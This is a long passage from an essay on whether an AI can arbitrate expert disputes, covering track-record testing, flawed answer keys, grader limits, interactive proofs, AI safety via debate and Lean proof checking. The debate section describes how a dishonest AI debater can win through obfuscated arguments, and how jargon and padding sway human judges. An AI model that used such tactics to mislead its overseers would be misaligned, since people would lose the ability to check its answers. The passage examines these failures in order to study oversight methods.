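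Asking an arbiter more questions can expose some faults. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight: if our vision were unreliable at random, it would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are random each time. If it is asked every question twice, it will contradict itself on 42 per cent of them. But a machine that gives the same wrong answer whenever a question is repeated will never contradict itself, so this check cannot distinguish it from a perfect one.

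### Which failure matters in a dispute

Alston thought that a circular argument could still justify its conclusion. If reliabilism is true and perception is reliable, the beliefs in the track record are justified, and so is the conclusion. But he added that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, their track record can justify believing that they are. This doesn't help someone trying to find out which sources to trust. An essay in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his overall position "surprisingly divided", because he still thought that such arguments could not provide some desirable status.

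The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of showing something. One is having a good argument for it with justified premises, and the other is having an argument that a particular audience can accept. A circular argument for a source's reliability might succeed in the first sense, but someone who doubts the source can't accept it, because she will doubt the premises for the same reason.

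The verdict gives the losing expert some reason to doubt the oracle, so she isn't just being stubborn if she remains unpersuaded. She can't remove that doubt by asking the oracle for more answers, just as someone with reason to think her colour vision is faulty can't restore her confidence in it by looking at more colours. So the circular argument fails to resolve the dispute.

Some philosophers think this is all that is wrong with circular arguments. Roxanne's case is a problem for them, because nobody doubts her gauge, and yet she seems to have learned nothing about whether it works. She resembles an onlooker who has no view about the abc conjecture, asks an oracle, and is impressed by how sensible it sounds. The onlooker lacks evidence that would probably have looked different if the arbiter were unreliable, and such evidence would also help the losing expert. An *independent check*, which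 is a way to find out whether an answer is right without relying on the arbiter that gave it, can provide it. If Roxanne had checked the tank with a dipstick each morning, her ten successes would have been evidence that the gauge works.

### Judging an AI as people judge experts

Most people can't check an expert's answer, but they still have to choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to do this: assess the issue oneself, or assess the reliability of the people testifying. The paper calls the first extremely unpromising, because the rest of us lack the experts' training. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took the second approach and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, not all of which carry over well to an AI: the arguments that the rivals give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people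 who judge experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

A novice who can't follow an argument between experts may still notice that one has a reply to every objection and the other has none. Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. He also mentions quick and smooth replies, but warns that a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing much. This sort of evidence is weaker when the speaker is a chatbot. It replies to everything quickly and fluently, so a listener can hardly tell from its fluency which subjects it has mastered. It will also produce a rebuttal to nearly any objection on request, and somebody still has to judge whether the rebuttal is any good.

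Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However accurate the guru is, learning that one follower or a thousand followers agree with him adds nothing. The same is true of followers who only sometimes repeat an opinion, if they are as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. Suppose one expert is right 70 per cent of the time, so that her opinion changes even odds on a yes-or-no question to 7 to 3. If a second expert is 80 per cent likely to repeat her opinion whether it is true or false, his agreement multiplies both sides of the odds by 0.8 and leaves them at 7 to 3.

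The second expert's agreement would support her view if he were more likely to agree with her when she was right than when she was wrong. That could be so if he had done his own experiment, or had listened to her reasons and looked for objections she had missed. Likewise, experts' agreement with an oracle supports its verdict if they formed their view before hearing it, but not if they adopted the view because of it. As more people consult the same oracle, fewer experts will have formed their view beforehand.

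On Goldman's account, a credential amounts to agreement with the people who grant it. A medical school certifies students who have learned the methods and facts it considers fundamental. An AI can sit the same examinations, but its pass may be weaker evidence of ability than a student's. Examiners know roughly what else people who pass can do because they have met many of them, whereas they have much less experience of machines. In a dispute, the people qualified to certify the arbiter may also have already taken sides.

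An AI has no career or consulting fees to protect, which may be an advantage. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But a machine's builders have interests, and so might whoever chose its training material. Goldman worried more about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders have trouble noticing them. A machine trained on the field's literature could easily pick them up.

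Track records are the kind of evidence about human experts that carries over best to a machine arbiter. Goldman thought they might be a novice's best evidence about human experts too. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even though they seem unable to, because a statement they cannot verify at one time may be one they can verify at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was correct, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will be able to tell. A novice can likewise watch a repaired air conditioner start working and infer that the mechanic knew something. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works.

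An AI is easier to test this way than a human expert. Goldman notes that a juror can't investigate the records of two expert witnesses. Few human experts would agree to answer a thousand test questions, but a machine can answer them in an afternoon. However, its record applies only to the version that was tested. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to extend some trust from proven experts to the people they trained, but he adds that some experts train others better than they do. The same caution applies to a new model from a company whose previous model did well.

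### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose that both sides of a dispute agree on 300 questions with known answers, and that the arbiter gets all 300 right. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, its chance of a perfect score would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5 per cent. With a higher error rate, the chance would be smaller still. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This is roughly the figure that an oracle needs if its verdict is to turn even odds into 99 to 1. Showing that the error rate is below a tenth of a per cent would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

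The 95 per cent means that a worse machine would rarely pass the test, not that this machine has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If a company tests twenty machines, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will score 300 out of 300. A buyer who hears only about the perfect score will overestimate that machine's reliability. The disputants should ask how many machines were tested, or test the chosen one again on new questions.

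The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will later ask. A sample of school arithmetic would show very little about number theory. A wider sample helps, but it can't include disputed questions, because they have no agreed answers to mark against. The 300 correct answers are therefore compatible with any error rate on disputed questions. An arbiter that was right about everything experts agree on, but no better than chance on what they dispute, would still get a perfect score.

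The test still has some value. Most people would rather consult a doctor who had diagnosed 300 ordinary cases correctly than one who hadn't, even about an unusual disease. But they are assuming that the skills needed for ordinary cases also help with unusual ones, and the score doesn't establish that. Sorting the test questions by how hard experts found them could provide some evidence. If the arbiter did as well on questions that took experts ten years to answer as on those that took them a day, there would be more reason to expect it to do well on one they haven't answered yet. If its accuracy fell steadily with difficulty, its perfect scores on easy questions would be misleading.

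*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on the use of AI against misinformation, finds the same weakness in using expert consensus as a standard. It discusses Peter Vickers's collection of scientific claims that he thinks will never be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star. A system that agreed with all of them would look reliable, but experts are most likely to reach lasting agreement on the easiest questions and to stay divided on harder ones. Matching the consensus is therefore poor evidence that the system is reliable on the harder questions. The paper adds that many political disputes are about questions outside that small collection of facts.

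### When the answer key is wrong

The calculation above assumes that the answer key is correct. Suppose instead that 15 of its 300 answers, or 5 per cent, are wrong. A perfect arbiter will disagree with the key on those 15 and score 95 per cent. An arbiter that shares all the key's mistakes and makes no others will score 100 per cent. Anyone who applies the calculation to the second arbiter will conclude that its error rate is below 1 per cent when it is actually 5 per cent.

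This could easily happen if the machine and the people who wrote the key had learned from the same books. It is most likely where a common mistake has become the standard view, and an independent arbiter would be most useful in those cases.

Answer keys can contain errors even in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a correction that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If each error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent. The actual effect was presumably smaller, since an error in a problem need not change its answer. Still, 42 per cent is a remarkable proportion for a subject in which people can find mistakes by reworking the problems, which is harder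 to do with an answer key on the causes of a war.

The obvious remedy is to recheck the questions on which the arbiter and the key disagree. This will catch some mistakes in the key, but it can also overstate the arbiter's accuracy. Suppose the key has 15 wrong answers out of 300. The arbiter shares ten of these mistakes, avoids the other five, and makes three of its own, so it initially scores 292. The examiners recheck the eight disagreements, find that the arbiter was right about five, and correct the key. The arbiter now scores 297, or 99 per cent, although it got only 287 right, or just under 96 per cent. The examiners did not recheck the ten shared mistakes, because the arbiter and the key agreed on those questions.

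To avoid this, the examiners have to recheck a random sample of the questions on which the machine and the answer key agreed, without asking the machine. Otherwise they will repeat Roxanne's mistake of using a source to establish its own reliability.

### When the truth arrives later

A better answer key is one that nobody has yet, such as the outcomes of future events. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask whether particular events will happen by a set date, and write down in advance what will count as a yes. Competitors give probabilities, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurred, a forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16.

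Such a test suits an AI arbiter well because the machine can't have read the answers, and the people who set the questions can't have put their own mistakes into the answer key. Rival experts can also answer the same questions, so everyone can compare their results with the machine's.

Testing a machine's forecasts against outcomes takes many questions. Suppose a machine gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If its forecasts are well judged, about 70 of the events will happen, but anything from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. So 100 questions are too few to distinguish this machine from one whose "70 per cent" events happen 65 per cent of the time. If the events are related, as when twenty of the questions depend on one election, the effective sample is smaller than 100.

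The larger limitation is that many expert disputes are about something other than what will happen next. Two economists may both expect inflation to fall but disagree about why. A machine's success at forecasting inflation would be only weak evidence that it can judge the cause, because a forecaster can do well by noticing patterns without knowing what produces them. If the economists can find an event that only one of their theories predicts, they can wait to see whether it happens, and may need an arbiter only to tell them what to do in the meantime.

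Breast screening would let people test an arbiter on actual disagreements. In many European programmes two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for further tests, a third reader or a panel decides. An AI could make that decision instead. These are disagreements between competent people that later evidence can often settle, though they are not quite expert disputes, because the readers often haven't discussed the case. A hospital could run the AI on old mammograms that two readers had disagreed about, and compare its decisions with what doctors eventually found.

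The arbiter's false alarms are easier to detect than the cancers it misses, though. If it calls a woman back, a biopsy may show within weeks whether she has cancer. If it doesn't call her back, a missed cancer comes to light only months or years later, and some grow so slowly that they never do. Researchers who counted only the women called back would see every false alarm and none of the missed cancers.

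Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 disagreements and 50 of the women have cancer. An arbiter that never calls anybody back will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 cancers. One that finds 45 of them but raises 100 false alarms will make 105 mistakes and be right only 89.5 per cent of the time. Most women would prefer the second. An arbiter's record should therefore list missed cancers and false alarms separately.

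### Disputes that have since been settled

Experts in other fields could try a test like the one on old mammograms. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and hardly any of them doubt it now. One could give an AI the evidence available in 1930, ask which side was right, and do the same for other old disputes. This would answer the objection that the test never includes disputed questions, because experts disagreed about these questions at the time.

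An AI trained on modern text is hard to test on past disputes because that text includes how they were settled. Telling it to ignore everything after, say, 1930 is not a safe remedy, since nobody could easily tell whether it had. A machine trained only on text from before the settlement would avoid this problem, but it would have less to learn from and would not be the machine people wanted to test. Otherwise, examiners have to wait for disputes that are settled after the machine's training ends.

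There won't be many such disputes. If an arbiter picked the winning side in all of 20, this would be very strong evidence that it wasn't guessing, since guessing would produce that result only about once in a million tries. But it would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the arbiter's error rate was below about 14 per cent, whereas 300 questions could establish a limit of 1 per cent.

Disputes that end may also be easier than those that don't, for the reason *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* gives about consensus in general. Perhaps the evidence would have arrived anyway, and the arbiter only predicted the result sooner. Experts can stop arguing before they have found the truth. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* draws on the political theorist Alfred Moore, who describes how dissenting experts sometimes accept a consensus for practical purposes while keeping their objections. An answer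 key written in 1940 would probably have listed continental drift as wrong. A test on settled disputes should include only those decided by a new observation or proof, and exclude those where the losing side simply gave up or retired.

Despite these drawbacks, this kind of test seems more useful for judging an arbiter than another thousand questions with easy answers. Twenty correct answers about real disputes are a small sample, but they are more direct evidence of how the arbiter will handle the next dispute.

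### Who grades the graders

Someone has to mark all these tests, and markers differ. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports on an AI that examined students by chat and graded them. When a second AI regraded 40 attempts from the transcripts, using the same rules, it gave exactly the same grade only 35 per cent of the time, although 80 per cent of its grades were within one level. The first AI had given the top grade 20 times, and the second gave it twice. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, since the second was a different model and read each transcript as a whole, while the first had graded during the chat. Two authors then graded ten transcripts. One was more lenient than the AI regraders, and the other was stricter than the first author, with grades that overlapped the regraders' grades. The stricter author had written the marking rules, and so has some authority on what the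 rules mean, but not on how much a student knew.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of what a grader can establish, starting from the fact that nobody can respond differently to two things they can't tell apart. If two proofs are identical except for a subtle gap in one, a grader who can't see the gap must apply the same standard to both, so her test can't reveal whether the machine sees it. If she can see the gap and the machine can't, she will find this out once she has tried both proofs, because the machine will give the same answer for both when she expects different ones.

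If the test meets certain conditions, passing all of it shows that a machine makes at least the distinctions the grader makes. It doesn't show how far the machine exceeds the grader, or whether the grader was discerning enough for the job, because a pass from an inadequate grader looks the same as a pass from an adequate one.

Mahran's result concerns discernment, the ability to tell things apart, which is less than competence. He considers a test in which the grader sends a message and accepts any reply she can't distinguish from it. He proves that no test she can grade certifies more about the machine's discernment than this one does, yet a machine that merely copied its input would pass. An arbiter has to know which of two proofs is valid, not only that they differ.

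The grader has limits too. To certify them we would need a more discerning grader, whose own limits would need certifying in turn, and Mahran says that this regress "has no privileged end point". The regress applies to human graders as much as to machines. Several graders together can do better than any one of them, because one may notice differences that another misses. Waiting can also help, because a person who has seen the eclipse or the biopsy result can mark answers that she could not have judged beforehand, even if she is no cleverer.

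No observation will settle the abc dispute, and the two sides would find it hard to agree on how to mark a test of an arbiter. Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix treated as identical objects that his theory keeps distinct. If he is right and they mark the test, an arbiter would gain marks for making the same mistake. If they are right and he marks it, an arbiter would lose marks for ignoring a distinction that makes no difference to the argument. They could mark a test together and keep only the questions on which their marks agreed, but that would exclude Corollary 3.12, whose proof is in dispute.

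## Disputes that end because the answer can be checked

If an arbiter gives both sides something they can check for themselves, they can accept its answer to that question even if they distrust it about everything else. They then don't have to rely on its record on old questions, which may be a poor guide to how it will do on the next one.

### Factors and shuffled graphs

Suppose two people disagree about whether 1,022,117 is a prime number. Someone who tried dividing it by each prime in turn would fail 168 times before finding one that worked. If an oracle tells the two people that the number equals 1,009 × 1,013, they can confirm with one multiplication that it isn't prime, and they would be just as sure if a known liar had told them. The gap in effort between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but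 nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on today's computers.

Some true answers have no such convenient evidence. In mathematics, a *graph* is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, but it's easy to see that their structures differ. With thousands of dots, a difference could be very hard to see, and there would be far too many relabellings to try (six dots already allow 720). An oracle can prove that two large graphs have the same structure by giving the right relabelling, but it may have no such simple proof that two graphs differ.

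An interactive proof, in which the checker asks questions and tosses coins, gets round this. Carl, who doubts the oracle's claim that two graphs differ, can carry out one round as follows:

1. He tosses a coin in secret, and takes the first graph if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails.
2. He relabels the dots of that graph at random and gives the oracle the result.
3. The oracle says which graph he started from.
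4. He compares its answer with the coin.

If the graphs differ in structure, shuffling preserves the difference, so a powerful enough oracle will always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, any shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the oracle can only guess how the coin landed. It has a one in two chance of guessing correctly in one round, and a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of doing so in twenty rounds in a row.

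Carl now has excellent reason to believe that the graphs differ, although he still has no idea how the oracle tells them apart. He relies on his coin, his shuffling and his ability to keep the tosses secret from the oracle. But if he shows Ruth a record of twenty correct answers, she may suspect that he told the oracle how the coin fell. Unlike a factorisation, which can convince anyone who reads it, this sort of proof convinces only the person who tossed the coin and those who trust that person, so each party to a dispute would have to run its own rounds.

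Around 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved a theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, that covers every question a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. For any of these questions, a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a checker who has little time and a supply of random numbers, and a false answer has only a tiny chance of being accepted. The method turns the question into algebra so that one false claim commits the prover to others that are false almost everywhere, which a random spot check will probably expose. The theorem covers many questions for which nobody knows any short written proof, but it applies only to questions exact enough for a computer to work on, and few expert disputes are that exact.

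### Two AIs and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method of this kind for ordinary language and human judges. Two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The aim was to use the verdicts to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

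Their clearest example is about counting primes. Suppose one AI, the claimant, says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, so the claimant also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Its two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. The other AI, the challenger, picks a half with a wrong figure, and the claimant has to do the same for that half. After twenty halvings the two are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

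Debate therefore shortens the regress of reasons a great deal. Someone demanding a reason for every part of the count would have to go through all million numbers, whereas the challenger follows a single line of questioning to its end. The regress must still end somewhere, in this case with a claim that the judge can check unaided. She doesn't have to be as clever as the debaters, and she needs credentials only for easy questions with known answers, the kind that a track record can test.

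In theory, if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with little time can get the right answer to any question that Shamir's theorem covers, including who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. In practice, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

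Checking one point is less certain to settle a dispute when the argument isn't structured like a sum. In another of the paper's examples, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. The one recommending Alaska objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the one recommending Bali replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can easily check how long the service takes, but this settles where to go only if the debaters have picked the point on which the choice depends. Arithmetic guarantees that a wrong total in the primes example leads to a wrong figure further down, but nothing similar guarantees that the best holiday will have the best answer about passports.

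The method also assumes that the judge will rule correctly on the last claim, and not choose the debater she finds more impressive. She needs access to the evidence too, since no debate can establish how a covered coin landed if nobody uncovers it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions another condition, from earlier work by Irving and Amanda Askell, that debate helps only judges who have some minimum level of ability. Only experiments can show whether people are above that level for a particular kind of question.

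### Flaws that neither side can find

The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could do an impractically large amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent who does far more. But these versions require the debaters to write out the whole argument, which loses much of the benefit of following a single line of argument.

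Following a single line of argument creates another difficulty. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't itself prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest claimant says that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one range does, but not which, so it has to guess. The claimant then divides the chosen range into ten more, and the challenger has to guess again. Unless it guesses right every time, the argument will end at a number that isn't a factor, and the claimant will win without needing to know the factors either.

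This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and people face it too. A mathematician may have good reason to think a 500-page proof is wrong, perhaps because it would imply something false, and still be unable to identify the error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the challenger an easier job. The challenger estimates how probable each part of the argument is, instead of having to find the false part. The claimant then has to pick a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. Its reward is proportional to the error in that estimate, so to win much it has to pick a part where the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose one of an argument's hundred parts is false and neither side can tell which. The challenger gives each part a 99 per cent chance of being true, while giving almost no chance to all hundred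 being true together. If the claimant picks at random, it will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is only one percentage point too low, and win little.

This makes it harder for an honest claimant to win, because the challenger can defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The guarantee that honest claimants can win therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small doubts. One of the paper's examples is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority. A proof whose hundred steps all have to be right is much more delicate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the proof could be as high as 100 per cent. When every way of breaking down an argument is too delicate, the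 method rejects the argument even if it is correct. That is a cautious rule for training an AI, but experts would still not know which side was right.

The main theorem was also wrong in an earlier version of the paper because of how that version defined stability. Three of the current version's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

### What happened when people judged AI debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Another team found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently work better than asking the judge directly.

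Later studies have tested people who begin with firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease that experts had already checked against journal articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single AI adviser argued for either the true or the false answer, assigned at random. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with the single adviser changed little, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Sceptics also finished with higher accuracy after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but that difference could have been due to chance.

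When the single adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only 49 per cent of them still gave the true answer at the end. But the study made the adviser wrong about half the time, which nobody would accept from an oracle. The study's figures imply that judges got about 84 per cent right when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to a better adviser, they would have done as well as with debate once it was right about 70 per cent of the time, and they would have got 79 per cent right with an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time. Debate is therefore most useful to people who don't know how far they can trust the machine, and the losing side in an expert dispute is usually in that position.

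The judges were also too sure of themselves. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would have scored 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the judges did after debates and better than they did after hearing a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people and ten topics that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went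 from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, but letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve it.

Debate did not reliably help weaker AI models when they were the judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Anyone replacing the human judge with a cheaper model would have to test that model first.

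Presentation affects human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

These results are much weaker than one would hope from the theory. The likely reason is that judges in the experiments usually had to decide which of two closing arguments was more convincing, whereas the judge in the prime-counting debate finishes with a number she can test. The judges were also mostly lay people. Experts could probably judge finer points, but in a dispute they would often be judging the very point they disagree about.

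### How Lean reduces what people have to trust

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of Kepler's conjecture that spheres can't be packed more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were "99 per cent sure". This didn't end the argument, so Hales set out to have a computer check every step, a project that lasted from 2003 to 2014.

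Lean, the proof language that the LANA team is using for Mochizuki's theory, is now the usual tool for such work. Lean's elaborator, a large program, translates what a person or an AI has written into a very plain logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step of the translation against a short list of rules. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel will normally reject the result, and at worst it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. So nobody has to trust the author of the proof, the AI that helped write it, or most of Lean.

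People have to trust the kernel, which has had bugs. But as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, versions of it exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Unlike a guru's followers, these versions are largely independent, so their agreement is some evidence that a proof is correct.

This arrangement had its most dramatic success in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was publishing before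 he had mastered a large part of the mathematics around it.

The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. According to their statement, which appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), experts had vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in the library, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. So someone who asks why these checkers should be trusted soon arrives at assumptions that nearly all mathematicians already make.

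The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as good an example as there is of people accepting a machine's answer without having to trust the machine. But the hypothesis was an open problem, not a dispute between two camps of experts. The proof also did not settle the matter at once. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

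### Whether the formal statement means what people meant

Suppose someone wants a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any number that 2 doesn't divide. The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and both count as prime under this definition. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written, not whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

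This was a small worry with the Riemann hypothesis. Xataka notes that the formal statement is one line long, was already in the library, and was not written by Alpöge. Mathematicians can read that line and the definitions behind it much more easily than 17 million lines.

The Navier–Stokes problem has been less straightforward. It asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had proved they can, and the proof passed Lean and checkers built by other people. Lean ended the argument about whether each step was valid. But mathematicians were still discussing whether the proof answers the original question, as Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reported in an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică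 sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

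Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the manuscripts' main results come with Lean proofs. The title says 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after a sign error was found in a proof. OpenAI also revised another fourteen. It warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might have problems. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said its involvement did not validate the results.

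When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. She may still ask whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean can't determine. Results without a Lean proof are no longer easier to check than to find. The model needed about three hours for each result, but one referee spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need fourteen years. If an arbiter produced answers at this rate without machine-checkable proofs, people would soon have little choice but to trust it or ignore it.

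### What Lean could do for the abc dispute

The usual way of checking a proof failed badly for Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. He was editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, though the other editors said he took no part in the decision, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Publication didn't persuade most of the doubters.

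In the spring of 2026, neither of the two Lean projects on Mochizuki's theory had a complete proof. The translators first have to find out what the text means. The length of the papers doesn't explain the lack of a proof very well, now that people have checked a proof of 17 million lines. De Moura says an AI took eleven days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job for which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned five years, but mathematicians already understood that proof.

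The abc conjecture has a short statement that both sides accept, so a complete Lean proof of it would settle whether the conjecture is true, whoever or whatever had written the proof. The proof could use Mochizuki's theory or have nothing to do with it, and Scholze wouldn't have to follow any of the argument.

The other question is whether Mochizuki's own proof works, and here the two sides disagree about the definitions. If a team wrote a version of Corollary 3.12 that treated certain objects as identical, and then showed that it failed, Mochizuki could reply that this was not his corollary. He has already made much the same objection to Scholze and Stix's argument. A formal refutation would apply only to the version the team wrote.

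Failure to produce a Lean proof would settle even less, because the kernel can reject one attempt without showing that every attempt would fail. So if Mochizuki is right, Lean could give his critics enough reason to accept his proof, but if he is wrong, the project might stay stuck for years.

Mathematicians have already done by hand much of what AI debate is supposed to do, narrowing an argument of about 500 pages to one step. If debate worked here as it does with primes, that step would be easy enough for a judge to settle, but it is the hardest part of the dispute. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto University, is organising an international research year in 2027 and 2028 to bring experts together on approaches outside the contested theory. He told Spektrum that the situation has a social side as well as a technical one.

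### Where a chain of checks can stop

The success with the Riemann hypothesis depended on a chain of checks that ended. In *Grading the Graders*, an August preprint, Yin (2026) says that in general such chains can end at the kernel of a system that can decide the matter by rule, at a definition, or at a conventional standard.

Carl's questions about the warden's thermometer end when the chain of better thermometers reaches a laboratory that works from the definition of the unit of temperature. People fixed that unit by agreement, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is accurate. Carl can still ask whether the warden has dropped the thermometer since it was last checked, and he would need an observation to answer that.

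A definition can give experts a way to check an answer, as one of Yin's medical examples shows. The Alvarado score adds up eight findings to help doctors judge whether a patient has appendicitis. Yin applied it to fictional cases in which a language model had made confident diagnoses. In one case, so much information was missing that the score could have been anything from 3 to 8, too wide a range to support the diagnosis. Two doctors who disagreed about the score could settle the matter by going back to the patient's record and adding up the findings, but they could still disagree about whether she had appendicitis.

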